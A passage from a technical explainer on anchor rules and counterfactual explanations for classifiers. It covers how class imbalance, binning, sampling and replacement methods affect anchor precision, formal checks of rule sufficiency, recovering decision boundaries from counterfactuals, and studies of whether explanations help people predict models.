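Approvals are harder to anchor on the branch's data because the lender refuses 65% of the branch's customers, compared with 46% of all possible applications. An applicant with an income of 0.9 and savings of 0.7 gets a loan, and the rule "income above 0.75" predicts this with a precision of 0.85 on the original reference data but only 0.70 on the branch's. At a threshold of 0.80, the rule would be an anchor on the original data but would need another predicate on the branch's.

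According to Seldon, class imbalance in the reference data can affect an anchor's precision. Alibi fills in the features outside the rule from that data, so if most of the data belong to one class, the sampled values tend to move the prediction towards that class. In Seldon's census example, the anchor for a low earner has only two predicates, "separated" and "female", with a precision of 0.95 and a coverage of 0.18. With the same model and reference data, the rule for a high earner has seven predicates and a precision of only 0.71, which is below the threshold.

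Seldon suggests balancing the data so that the search can find anchors for both classes. But the stated precision then applies to the balanced data. Suppose an auditor balances the rows by predicted class, and 95% of the rows that satisfy a rule are predicted to be high-income. If the original data had one high-income prediction for every three low-income ones, the rule's precision on that data would be about 86%.

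A long anchor can also mean that the case is close to the decision boundary. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a man with a 57% predicted probability of earning more than $50,000. His anchor has nine predicates, out of twelve features, because almost any change to his record changes the prediction. They had trained the model on balanced data, so imbalance is an unlikely cause. An auditor can't tell from the rule's length which cause is responsible, but she can rerun the search with balanced reference data and see whether the rule gets shorter.

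For the majority class, imbalance can produce an empty anchor. If a model predicts "low income" for 96% of the sampled people, the empty anchor meets a threshold of 0.95, and Alibi returns it. This means that the sampled changes rarely altered the prediction, not that the model ignores every feature.

### Bins that are too coarse

The applicant with an income of 0.9 and savings of 0.4 has a score of −0.04, so the lender only just refuses her. With Alibi's default quartile cuts, no rule for her has a precision above 0.85. The best one is "income at most 1.125 and savings at most 0.75". If the precision threshold were 0.95, Alibi would log a warning and return a rule whose precision is below the threshold.

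Adding predicates that confine both features to her own bins lowers the rule's precision to 0.23, because the lender approves most of that small box.

Cutting at every tenth percentile solves the problem. The search can then consider the rule "income at most 0.9 and savings at most 0.45", which covers 18% of all applications and holds for every one of them. The bins caused the failure, not any irregularity in the lender's behaviour. Finer cuts make the search longer, since each numerical feature now contributes nine predicates instead of three.

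### Impossible combinations

Alibi overwrites only the features named in a rule, so testing "never married" can produce a never-married man whose relationship is still listed as "husband". The model still classifies him, and that prediction counts towards the rule's precision. Long rules are more likely to produce such contradictions, because few real rows satisfy them and Alibi then draws more of the features separately.

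The effect on precision can be large, in either direction. Suppose every real applicant's savings equal her income. The lender then refuses 90% of real applicants with incomes between 0.375 and 0.75, but Alibi still reports a precision of 0.61, because it combines each sampled income with savings from an unrelated row. If savings were always 1.5 minus income, the lender would refuse only 33% of these applicants, and Alibi would again report 0.61. Income and savings each have the same distribution in all three cases, so an auditor couldn't detect the difference by examining one column at a time. She would have to look at real rows that satisfy the rule.

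### Different runs and conflicting rules

The search is random, so two runs on the same input can return different rules. *A Sea of Words* measured this by running the original Anchors code ten times on each of a set of restaurant reviews classified by a ten-layer neural network. It compared every anchor with a fixed list of words, using the Jaccard similarity (the number of shared words divided by the number of words in either set), which ranges from 0 to 1. For half of the reviews, the similarity was the same in all ten runs. Its standard deviation averaged 0.17 across all the reviews, so it varied considerably for the other half.

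Anchors are least stable for confident predictions. If a review is so positive that the prediction would change only after many words were removed, many short rules pass the threshold, and the search returns one of them more or less arbitrarily. Anchors are also less stable for longer documents. On restaurant reviews averaging 11 words, the default search agreed closely with an exhaustive one, with similarities between 0.87 and 1.00 for five models. On Yelp reviews averaging 133 words, the similarity was still 1.00 for the two simplest models but between 0.68 and 0.75 for the other three.

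Alibi lets the user fix the random seed, which makes a result repeatable but hides how much results vary between seeds. An auditor should therefore try several seeds before drawing strong conclusions from the choice of predicates.

Anchors for different inputs can also conflict. At a precision threshold of 0.90, "income at most 0.75 and savings at most 1.125" is an anchor for refusal (precision 0.907), and "income above 0.375 and savings above 0.75" is an anchor for approval (precision 0.92). About 6% of all applications satisfy both rules, including one with an income of 0.6 and savings of 0.8, which the lender refuses. Each rule meets the threshold on average, but the exceptions are concentrated where the two overlap.

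*On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* found conflicts between anchors in every rerun of the 2018 experiments. For each pair of anchors with different predictions, a logic solver checked whether any input could satisfy both. The table gives the percentage of pairs that conflicted.

| Model | Reoffending | Loans | Incomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.25 | 1.18 | 3.27 |
| Boosted trees | 0.31 | 2.47 | 4.03 |
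| Neural network | 0.52 | 1.07 | 3.61 |
| Logistic regression | 7.81 | 9.38 | 7.86 |

The percentages are small, but there are so many pairs of anchors that 3,212 conflicted for the neural network on incomes. Some of these conflicts may have no practical importance, because the solver ruled out impossible values of a single feature, such as a length that is both 17 and above 30, but not combinations of different features that don't occur in real life.

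The researchers suggest that more accurate models tend to have a lower percentage of conflicting pairs. The loan data fit this poorly, because logistic regression had by far the highest percentage even though its test accuracy (83.5%) was almost equal to the best model's (83.6%).

Ribeiro and colleagues expected conflicts to be rare, partly because their method for choosing a small set of anchors favours rules that overlap little. The rerun compared all the anchors for the validation set, so it doesn't test that argument. They advise anyone who finds a conflict to investigate further and perhaps raise the precision threshold.

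### Replacing words in a text

For a text, the perturbation distribution depends on what replaces the words outside the anchor. Seldon offers three choices.

The simplest way to perturb a text is to replace some of its words with a token that stands for an unknown word. "This is a good book" might become "This UNK a good UNK". For a classifier that only counts familiar words, this is the same as deleting the words, so precision measures whether the anchor's words are enough to keep the prediction when others are removed. The token itself may affect other classifiers' predictions, and nobody would write the resulting sentences.

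Alibi can instead substitute words of the same grammatical type, favouring those with similar meanings. The sentences are more natural, but their meaning may change too little to test the rule well. If "good" usually becomes "great", a rule that leaves out "good" can still have a high precision. Lowering the `temperature` setting puts more weight on the most similar words, which would tend to raise precision without any change in the model.

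The third choice is a language model from the BERT family, which fills the gaps with words that suit the context. It can fill them all at once, choosing each word independently, or one after another, which keeps the words consistent but takes much longer. To save time, Alibi can also prepare fewer sentences with gaps and fill each one several times. For 100 samples, it might prepare only ten and fill each ten times, which makes the samples less varied.

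*A Sea of Words* compared two ways of replacing words, the unknown-word token and BERT, on 50 restaurant reviews. BERT took ten times as long and produced longer anchors, presumably because its fluent replacements can reverse a sentence's sentiment, whereas the token only removes evidence. The 2018 paper describes replacement by similar words, but the code its first author released uses the token by default and doesn't offer similar words. A text anchor's precision therefore means little unless it is reported with the replacement method.

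### Which words the search selects

*A Sea of Words* also works out mathematically which words end up in an anchor for some simple text classifiers. The analysis replaces the approximate search with an exhaustive one over every subset of the document's words. This search picks the shortest subset whose true precision is at least 0.95, breaking ties by highest precision and then at random. Hidden words become an unknown-word token outside the classifier's vocabulary.

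Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers*, describe two further assumptions as restrictive. The classifier has only two classes, and it reads a document as a list of word weights. In the main results, a word's weight is its count in the document multiplied by its inverse document frequency,

v = ln( (N + 1) / (n + 1) ) + 1,

where N is the number of documents in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. Rare words therefore have a larger v.

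Under these assumptions, an anchor never includes a word that the classifier ignores, but the real search sometimes returns one that does. In 100 runs on a classifier that gave the word "indie" a weight of zero, four of the ten most common anchors included "indie", though the search didn't return those four often. An auditor who saw one of them could wrongly conclude that the classifier uses the word.

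An anchor can also omit a word that the classifier needs. Suppose a classifier labels a review positive only if it contains both "very" and "good". To make each altered copy, the search removes each occurrence of a word outside the anchor independently with probability 1/2. If "very" occurs four times, all four occurrences disappear with probability 1/16, so the rule "good" has a precision of 93.75% and falls below the threshold. With a fifth "very", that probability drops to 1/32, the precision rises to 96.9%, and "good" alone becomes the anchor. The classifier would still reject a review that said only "The food is good", even though it satisfies the anchor.

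LIME doesn't have this fault because it removes all copies of a word together. Lopardo and Garreau (2022), in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, show that it gives "very" and "good" equal weight however often each occurs. They also tested a classifier that labels a review positive if it contains either "good" or both "not" and "bad". When all three words were present, the anchor was "good" alone, while LIME gave weight to all three. The anchor is correct, since "good" is enough for a positive label, but it doesn't show that "not" and "bad" together are also enough.

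For a linear classifier, which multiplies each word's weight by a coefficient λ and sums the results, the exhaustive search adds words from highest to lowest λv until the rule is precise enough. It never adds words that count against the prediction. In a collection of 1,000 reviews, a word found in nine of them has a v of 5.6, and one found in 499 has a v of 1.7. The rarer word goes into the anchor first even if its coefficient is 1 and the common word's is 3.

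This result depends on approximating the precision with a normal distribution, for anchors no longer than half the document. The proven limit on the approximation's error shrinks as the number of different words in the document grows, but it is at least 1 for documents with fewer than 52, so it doesn't constrain the error for an eleven-word restaurant review. The approximation still fit well in simulations with far fewer words.

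On real reviews, anchors matched the top words by λv well only for uncertain predictions. With a logistic regression, the average Jaccard similarity was 0.69 for restaurant reviews, 0.35 for Yelp reviews and 0.32 for film reviews. Among predictions with a confidence below 75%, it rose to 0.82, 0.80 and 0.59. Neural networks showed a similar pattern when the gradient with respect to each word replaced its coefficient.

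### Checking rules against every possible input

Sampling can miss exceptions, but a solver with access to the model's internals can prove whether any exist. In formal work on explanations, a set of features S is sufficient for the prediction on x if

f(z) = f(x) for every possible input z that agrees with x on all the features in S.

*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) applied this test to anchors for boosted trees. It translated the trees into logical formulas and used a solver to search for an input that satisfied the anchor but received a different class. The rule holds everywhere if the solver proves that no such input exists. If the solver finds one, the method repairs the rule by starting with all the features of the case and removing each in turn unless the prediction could then change. It tries to remove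 the features outside the anchor first so that the repaired rule stays close to the original.

One example is a small model that classifies animals. For a pit viper, the anchor for the prediction "reptile" was "no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins". A toad from the same data set satisfies all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The repaired rule has six conditions, including a tail and no legs.

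The larger test used five data sets and an explanation for every distinct case. An exception is any possible input that satisfies the explanation but that the classifier assigns to a different class.

| Data set | Cases | Anchors with an exception | LIME explanations with an exception | Mean size of anchor | Mean size after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes | 5,579 | 80.5% | 61.3% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
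| Loans | 4,414 | 3.0% | 24.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending, North Carolina | 3,696 | 99.4% | 94.1% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Reoffending, COMPAS | 778 | 84.4% | 71.9% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit | 1,000 | 99.7% | 85.3% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

LIME had an advantage in this comparison. It requires the user to set how many features it returns, and the experimenters set this to the size of an explanation they had already proved sufficient. A larger set of features is more likely to be sufficient.

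Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, concludes from this line of work that the features reported by methods such as Anchors are usually not sufficient and can mislead people by leaving out critical features. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* reached a similar result for neural networks in 2025.

Ribeiro and colleagues require an anchor to be sufficient only "with high probability", but the percentages in the table count rules with at least one exception, however rare. The lender's rule "income at most 0.75 and savings at most 0.75" would count as a failure despite its precision of 0.995.

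In simulations by Ribeiro and colleagues in 2018, anchors kept a precision of at least 93% on real test data. The researchers also asked 26 students with some training in machine learning to predict a model's output on new cases or answer "I don't know". Two tasks used tabular data and had ten cases each, and two used questions about a picture and had twenty cases each. After seeing one anchor, the students were right in 93% to 100% of their predictions across the four tasks, compared with 58% to 98% after seeing one LIME explanation. But on the income task, the students who saw an anchor made predictions for 43% of the cases, while the average anchor in the simulations covered only about 10%. Some of their correct predictions were therefore probably about cases that the anchor didn't cover.

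But the reply doesn't help someone who takes the rule literally. Seldon's documentation makes that easy to do, because it gives the probabilistic formula but also tells readers that the prediction should stay the same regardless of the features outside the anchor. An auditor can't determine from a precision of 0.95 whether a lender ever approves a certain kind of applicant, and the toad example shows that an exception can be an ordinary case.

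The solver may also be too strict, because it counts impossible exceptions, such as a husband recorded as female. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) reports a test that excluded inputs contradicting known relationships between the features. This removed some of the exceptions. The share of correct explanations was then mostly above 60% for Anchors, above 80% for SHAP (which scores each feature's contribution) and above 40% for LIME. Most of the correct explanations from all three methods included unnecessary features.

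Rules aren't necessarily reliable even when the model itself consists of rules. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) proves that if a rule in such a model applies to a case, and no rule with a different prediction can overlap with it, the features in the rule are always sufficient for the prediction. But rule-learning software often produces overlapping rules. Among pairs of rules with different predictions, about half overlapped in models from the toolkit Orange, and 99% did in models from Boomer, which deliberately combines overlapping rules to improve accuracy.

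For the boosted trees in the 2019 test, checking an anchor took between 0.05 and 1.33 seconds on average, and a basic repair took between 0.12 and 8.26 seconds. Finding the smallest exception-free rule took about a minute per case on the German credit data. These models had 50 shallow trees per class. Marques-Silva calls scaling to complex models the best-known limitation of formal methods. An auditor with only black-box access can't use the solver, but she can still test a rule on fresh samples from a distribution she chooses.

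## What the two explanations show about the boundary

The closest counterfactual to an input and an anchor for it both mark out a region around the input. Because no input nearer than the counterfactual changes the class, the model gives the same answer everywhere inside a circle (a ball, with more features) centred on the input, with the counterfactual on its edge. For the refused applicant, this circle has a radius of 0.3, and the lender refuses every application inside it, about 13% of the square of possible applications. One of the applicant's anchors, "income at most 0.75 and savings at most 0.75", covers 25% of the square, and the lender approves about one in 200 of the applications in it.

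The circle stops growing as soon as it touches the boundary, no matter how much room there is on the other side. The box extends to zero income and zero savings.

The two explanations can also seem to contradict each other. The applicant's closest counterfactual lies just past (0.74, 0.68), for example at (0.745, 0.684), where both values are below 0.75. The lender could give her the anchor as the reason for refusing her and then advise changes that leave her inside it. Both explanations would be correct, because the counterfactual is one of the rare exceptions to the anchor.

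### Distance and direction

The circle is free of exceptions only if the counterfactual really is the closest one, which a gradient search or CFRL can't guarantee.

The closest counterfactual also shows which way the boundary faces. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, proved that the straight line from an input to its closest counterfactual meets the boundary at a right angle wherever the boundary is smooth. Yadav and colleagues had already shown this for flat boundaries. In the proof, the boundary touches the same ball at the counterfactual but can't enter it, because any boundary point inside would be closer to the input. Two smooth surfaces that touch without crossing have the same tangent plane where they touch, and a ball's tangent plane is perpendicular to the radius at that point.

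For the refused applicant, the change is (0.24, 0.18), which is 0.3 times (0.8, 0.6), the lender's two weights. Because the lender's boundary is flat, this one counterfactual reveals the whole boundary. If the boundary were curved, one counterfactual would reveal only the tangent, which approximates the boundary well nearby and less well further away.

Tree models don't have smooth boundaries. The lender that uses three voting trees approves anyone with an income above 0.8, or with an income above 0.6 and savings above 0.9, so its boundary consists of horizontal and vertical edges. For an applicant with an income of 0.55 and savings of 0.85, the closest approved point is just past the corner at (0.6, 0.9). The line to it is diagonal, and an auditor who assumed that this line meets the boundary at a right angle would infer a sloping boundary that doesn't exist.

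### Three counterfactuals for one applicant

The result about right angles also depends on measuring distance in a straight line. The next table compares three counterfactual searches for the applicant with 0.5 in income and 0.5 in savings, using the lender with the simple formula. The third search moves straight towards a class prototype with an income of 0.6 and savings of 1.5. The last column is for an auditor who draws a line through each counterfactual at right angles to the change, treats that line as the boundary and uses it to predict every decision.

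| Search | Crosses the boundary at | Change in income | Change in savings | Straight-line distance | Total change | Applications misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest straight-line distance | (0.74, 0.68) | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0% |
| Smallest total change | (0.875, 0.5) | 0.375 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 21% |
| Straight path to the prototype | (0.54, 0.94) | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 31% |

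A reader who took these as the lender's reasons for refusing the applicant would reach three different conclusions. In the first, income matters somewhat more than savings. In the second, savings play no part, although the lender gives them a weight of 0.6. In the third, savings account for about nine tenths of the change. The model and the applicant are the same each time, so the distance measure and the steering determine which features look responsible.

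The second search picks income because income has the larger weight, so the applicant needs 0.375 more of it, compared with 0.5 more savings. If savings had twice the median absolute deviation of income, and the search used the scaled distance that Wachter and colleagues recommend, changing savings alone would count as a distance of 0.25 instead of 0.5, and income, rather than savings, would seem not to matter. The third result also depends on the reference data. With a prototype at (1.5, 0.6), the search would cross the boundary at about (0.85, 0.53), and nearly all of the change would be in income.

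All three counterfactuals still correctly describe what the lender would do. An auditor can learn more from the third one by undoing its changes one at a time. If she takes an approved point just past (0.54, 0.94) and resets either income or savings alone to 0.5, the lender refuses. Each refused input differs from the approved one in a single feature, so these two extra queries establish that the lender uses both income and savings.

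### Changes that flip and conditions that keep

A counterfactual shows changes that are enough to flip a prediction, while an anchor shows conditions that are nearly always enough to keep it. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) classifies anchors as sufficiency-based explanations and gives the usual names for the exact versions of both ideas. The exact version of an anchor is an abductive explanation, a minimal set of features that is always sufficient for the prediction. The exact version of a counterfactual is a contrastive explanation, a minimal set of features that can be changed, with all others held fixed, to flip the prediction.

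If a set of features fixes the prediction, every counterfactual must change at least one of them. An abductive explanation must therefore share at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. The refused applicant can get a loan by raising income alone above 0.875 or savings alone above 1, so she has two contrastive explanations, and her only abductive explanation contains both features. It includes savings even though the counterfactual with the smallest total change changes only income. For a poorer applicant whose income and savings are both 0.1, no amount of savings within the range is enough to get the loan, so her income alone fixes the refusal.

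Unlike abductive explanations, anchors allow exceptions and cover ranges of values. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) describes probabilistic versions of necessity and sufficiency. A condition's sufficiency is the share of cases satisfying it that receive the prediction, which for an anchor is its precision. Its necessity is the share of cases receiving the prediction that satisfy the condition. For refusals, the rule "income at most 0.75" has a sufficiency of 77% and a necessity of 84%. Adding "savings at most 0.75" raises the sufficiency to 99.5% and lowers the necessity to 54%. An auditor can calculate necessity from Alibi's output by multiplying precision by coverage and dividing by the overall refusal rate.

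Nearly half of the lender's refusals therefore fall outside this anchor, but the lender still approves 72% of the applications outside it. "Every refusal is inside the anchor" and "every application outside the anchor is approved" are logically equivalent, but the share of refusals inside the anchor can differ from the share of outside applications that are approved. A report that calls a condition "54% necessary" should state which share it means.

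*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) measures the necessity of a feature's value by how often a counterfactual search succeeds when it can change only that feature. To measure sufficiency, it holds the feature fixed and lets the search change all the others. For the lender's refused applicants, a perfect search that could change only income would always succeed. One that could change only savings would succeed for 82% of them and fail for those with an income of 0.125 or less. The necessity measure therefore shows that savings also affect the decision, which the sparse counterfactual did not show.

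The distinction matters to anyone trying to predict a model's output. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) showed students a review that a neural network had classified as positive: "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events." The anchor was the single word "bittersweet". The students then predicted the class of an edited version in which "teary" replaced "bittersweet" and two other words were changed. The anchor no longer applied, so it gave them no information about the new prediction, which was negative. Across all explanation types in the study, 7 of 13 responses were right, and no type improved on the students' earlier accuracy for this review.

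### Long and empty anchors as signals

Seldon treats a long anchor as a possible sign that the input is close to the decision boundary. An empty anchor shows that the sampled changes rarely alter the prediction, but not that the boundary is far away.

Both inferences can fail badly, as a second invented lender shows. It uses ten independent features, each uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, and approves an application only if all ten are above 0.5, which happens once in 1,024 applications. An applicant with 0.9 on every feature is 0.4 from the boundary, close to the maximum of 0.5 for an approved applicant. Yet her anchor needs all ten predicates, because leaving one out halves the precision, and it covers only 0.1% of applications. Another applicant has 0.9 on nine features and 0.49 on the tenth. He is only 0.01 from the boundary, but the empty rule predicts his refusal with a precision of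 99.9%.

Ribeiro and colleagues named rare classes as another cause of long anchors. Imbalanced reference data, coarse bins or an early mistake in a greedy search can also lengthen an anchor.

An input can be close to the boundary even if its anchor is short and has wide coverage. For the lender with three trees, the rule "income at most 0.75 and savings at most 0.9" covers 30% of applications and has no exceptions. It is a valid anchor for the applicant with 0.5 in both features, who is 0.3 from the boundary, and for one with an income of 0.7 and savings of 0.89, who is 0.01 from it.

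Seldon also writes that an empty anchor signals "no salient subset of features that is necessary" for the prediction. This confuses necessity with sufficiency. The man with 0.49 has an empty anchor, yet his tenth feature is necessary for his refusal, since raising it slightly would get him the loan.

An unusually long or empty anchor is therefore a reason to measure the distance to the boundary directly with a counterfactual search. If a two-class model returns probabilities, a value near 50% is a simpler sign of a close decision than the anchor's length.

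### What many counterfactuals recover

Since each closest counterfactual gives a point on a smooth boundary and the tangent there, enough of them give an approximation of the whole boundary. Dissanayake and Dutta worked out how many it takes. Suppose that the inputs the model accepts form a convex region, one without dents, and that its boundary curves smoothly. Each tangent then cuts away part of the space that the region can't occupy. With n random queries and d features, the share of inputs that the approximation misclassifies shrinks roughly in proportion to

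n^(−2/(d−1)).

With two features, doubling the number of queries reduces the error to a quarter, but with 21 features, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many queries. In tests on spherical boundaries, the error fell faster than this.

For a neural network with a common type of unit called ReLU, the boundary consists of flat pieces, and one closest counterfactual is enough to recover each piece. They divide the boundary into k small pieces and show that the chance of recovering all of them is at least

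1 − k(1 − v)ⁿ,

where v is the share of the input space from which the closest counterfactual lands on the piece that is hardest to reach. With 50 pieces and a v of 1%, about 690 queries give a 95% chance. A more convoluted boundary has more pieces and smaller values of v, so it needs more queries.

Companies usually explain refusals but not approvals, which makes the boundary harder to recover. If the first invented lender explained both, one query would always reveal its boundary. If it explained only refusals, one random query would reveal the boundary 46% of the time, which is the lender's refusal rate, and five queries would raise the chance to 95%.

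Real systems rarely return the exact closest counterfactual, so researchers usually train a surrogate, a model that imitates the original, on the answers they collect. They typically measure success by fidelity, the share of test inputs on which the surrogate and the original agree. An early method labelled each counterfactual as an ordinary approved case. Training tends to leave a gap between the boundary and the examples on either side. Because the counterfactuals are right next to the true boundary, the surrogate's boundary moves into the refused region. Dissanayake and Dutta avoid this by training the surrogate to give each counterfactual a score of at least 0.5, without pushing the score higher.

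In *RECAST*, Zhao, Krieger and colleagues (2026) compared both methods with their own, using fewer data. They point out that a few counterfactuals for refusals fit many different boundaries, so they try to reproduce the model's decisions without locating its boundary. Their method builds a prototype of each class from that class's examples and, with less weight, the counterfactuals. It then assigns a new input to the class with the nearer prototype. The table gives percentage fidelity when the original model is a neural network.

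| Data set | Ordinary labels, 400 queries | Dissanayake and Dutta, 400 queries | Ordinary labels, 100 inputs per class | Dissanayake and Dutta's method, 100 inputs per class | RECAST, 100 inputs per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes | 91 | 94 | 80.1 | 84.3 | 90.8 |
| Reoffending, COMPAS | 92 | 96 | 41.5 | 76.5 | 85.5 |
| Home equity credit | 91 | 96 | 42.7 | 64.4 | 69.6 |

The first two columns of results come from Dissanayake and Dutta and the last three from Zhao and colleagues. The number of queries doesn't explain the gap between the two sets of results. With 100 queries on the home equity data, Dissanayake and Dutta's experiments gave 91% with ordinary labels and 95% with their method. The networks and the counterfactual searches differed, and an auditor can't assume that a published fidelity will carry over to her case. On a fourth data set, of house prices, RECAST reached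 71.2% and Dissanayake and Dutta's method reached 71.6%.

The type of counterfactual greatly affects fidelity when the surrogate treats counterfactuals as ordinary approved cases. On the income data, fidelity with ordinary labels ranged from 36% to 93% across five ways of generating counterfactuals, while RECAST stayed between 91% and 92%. Both groups examined the model's scores for the counterfactuals and found that many generators overshoot the boundary. Zhao and colleagues also found that RECAST's advantage shrank with more queries, until an ordinary model trained on labelled inputs without counterfactuals was good enough.

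High overall fidelity can hide errors near the boundary, the region an auditor cares about most. If a surrogate copied the first lender's boundary but put it 0.05 too far to one side, it would still agree with the lender on about 96% of applications, and every disagreement would involve an applicant within 0.05 of the boundary. Zhao and colleagues therefore also measure fidelity on inputs that the original model scores between 0.45 and 0.55.

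### Exact recovery of tree models

The result about right angles fails for tree models because their boundaries have straight edges, but those edges also make the models easier to copy exactly. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, query the point at the centre of the input space and ask for its closest counterfactual within that space. Any feature that differs between the two points has a threshold at the counterfactual's value, so they split the space there and repeat the process in each part. A part with no counterfactual belongs entirely to one class.

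The lender with three trees refuses the first query, at (0.75, 0.75). The closest counterfactual raises income just past 0.8, which reveals the first threshold. The part above this threshold contains no refusals. The centre of the part below is (0.4, 0.75), and the closest counterfactual there changes both features, revealing the thresholds at 0.6 and 0.9. These three queries find every threshold, and the remaining queries confirm that each part has only one class. By the researchers' worst-case formula, a model with two thresholds on one feature and one on another needs at most 11 queries.

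In the worst case, the number of queries is roughly the product of the numbers of thresholds on each feature, so five features with ten thresholds each could take about 100,000 queries. The researchers prove that no method that keeps dividing the space in this way can have a better worst-case ratio between the queries it uses and the queries needed by someone who already knows the model and only has to verify it. In their experiments on decision trees, the method reached perfect fidelity with orders of magnitude fewer queries than the previous exact method, which also needed to know which leaf of the tree each input reached. For random forests, the number of queries grew more slowly than the size of the forest.

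The method depends on a service that returns the closest counterfactual within any region the auditor names, which is far more than a refused applicant receives. When Zhao and colleagues gave the method a fixed set of 100 inputs per class and no further queries, its fidelity on decision trees was between 65% and 84%.

Khouna and colleagues also found that surrogates trained on DiCE's counterfactuals had higher fidelity than those trained on the exact closest counterfactuals from OCEAN, probably because DiCE's were more varied and did not all lie next to the boundary.

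Many anchors together describe the inside of each class better than its edge. A box without exceptions can touch the first lender's sloping boundary only at a corner, so a set of boxes leaves a row of triangular gaps. An auditor could recover the whole line from one exact counterfactual, but ten boxes placed as well as possible on the refused side would still miss about 4% of all applications, all of them next to the boundary.

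### Whether people predict a model better

The surrogate experiments measure what a program can learn from explanations. A person sees far fewer of them and has to remember what they mean. In Ribeiro and colleagues' 2018 study of 26 students, those who saw one anchor were nearly always right when they made a prediction, but they often declined to make one. Multiplying their accuracy by the share of cases in which they made a prediction gives a rough estimate of the share of all cases they got right.

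| Task | No explanation | One LIME explanation | One anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes | 44% | 61% | 43% |
| Reoffending | 53% | 54% | 24% |
| Questions about a first picture | 24% | 41% | 30% |
| Questions about a second picture | 21% | 41% | 27% |

By this measure, LIME did better than anchors on every task. Anchors mainly helped students recognise when they didn't know, which is useful to an auditor who would otherwise draw a false conclusion. Anchors were also quicker to use. On the income task, students took an average of 13 seconds per prediction with one anchor and 28.5 seconds with one LIME explanation. A second explanation narrowed the difference in accuracy on that task. Students were right in 87% of their predictions with two anchors and 90% with two LIME explanations.

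Hase and Bansal designed their study to remove this ambiguity. Their 32 students always predicted the model's answer, and right and wrong model answers were equally common, so nobody could do well by guessing the true label. The students first made predictions without explanations, then saw explanations and predicted the same cases again. In one test the explanations were for other cases, and in the other the students saw a case explained and predicted how the model would answer after the case was edited. The study used film reviews and census income data and collected 2,166 responses.

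One of the five methods showed a path to a counterfactual, an input on the other side of the boundary. It searched for one that could be reached in as few edits as possible and displayed the model's score after each edit. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Anchors | Counterfactual path | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | +1.7 ± 9.4 | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +1.0 ± 9.6 |
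| Incomes | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Predicting other cases | +0.9 ± 10.5 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +5.7 ± 9.1 |
| Predicting edited cases | +5.7 ± 7.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |

Only LIME's improvement on incomes is clearly different from zero. The intervals are wide enough that anchors or counterfactuals could help by ten points or not at all, so the study doesn't show that they are useless. Combining all the methods did no better, with changes of 3.8 points on reviews and 0.3 on incomes.

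Later experiments are larger or use different explanations, and their results are also mixed. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, recruited 340 people online to predict how a neural network would classify wines or mushrooms. Participants saw the rules of a small decision tree, the weights of a linear model or a mixture of the two. These explanations described the network as a whole, so the rules were not anchors. Participants who could see the rules predicted 79% of the mushroom cases correctly, compared with 66% for those who could see the weights. Accuracy with the rules fell to 64% when participants had to remember them.

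The same participants found it harder to produce a counterfactual than to predict an answer. They were asked to change one attribute of a wine so that the network's answer would change. Those who had learned the weights succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 27% for those who had learned the rules. The rules group made smaller changes, probably because they were trying to recall exact thresholds. The groups did not differ significantly for mushrooms.

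*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested counterfactuals that give an interval of values instead of a single point. Participants who received them understood the model significantly better than a control group. But when participants had to mimic the AI's behaviour, the type of explanation made no significant difference. Earlier studies of ordinary counterfactuals have had mixed results on whether they improve measured understanding, although people fairly consistently report that they understand better.

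Two studies measured agreement with the AI and self-reported understanding rather than prediction. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) found that, in the group whose AI had low accuracy, average agreement with the AI rose from 3.16 to 3.48 after participants saw counterfactuals. The increase could reflect better understanding or misplaced trust. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people assessing loan applications reported understanding the interface less well when it included counterfactuals. Twelve participants called rules useful and easy to understand, and twelve complained that the rules lacked reasoning.

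People's opinions of an explanation may reveal little about what they have learned from it. Hase and Bansal asked students to rate each explanation from 1 to 7 and found no evidence that the ratings predicted which students would correctly predict the model's next answer. On film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in students' accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points.

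## Why a valid counterfactual can mislead

A valid counterfactual shows only that the current model puts one particular changed input in the other class. An applicant who learns that she would have got a loan with more savings may also assume, without support from the counterfactual, that even greater savings would get her the loan, that the result will be the same next month, and that saving more is a sensible step for her.

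### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is a slightly changed input that makes a classifier give a wrong answer. Attackers of image classifiers look for the smallest change that flips the label, and the closest counterfactual is defined the same way. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) mathematically compares the algorithms that generate counterfactuals with those that generate adversarial examples, for models that are roughly linear near the input.

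One well-known attack, DeepFool, moves an input by

δ = −( f(x) / ‖w‖₂² ) w,

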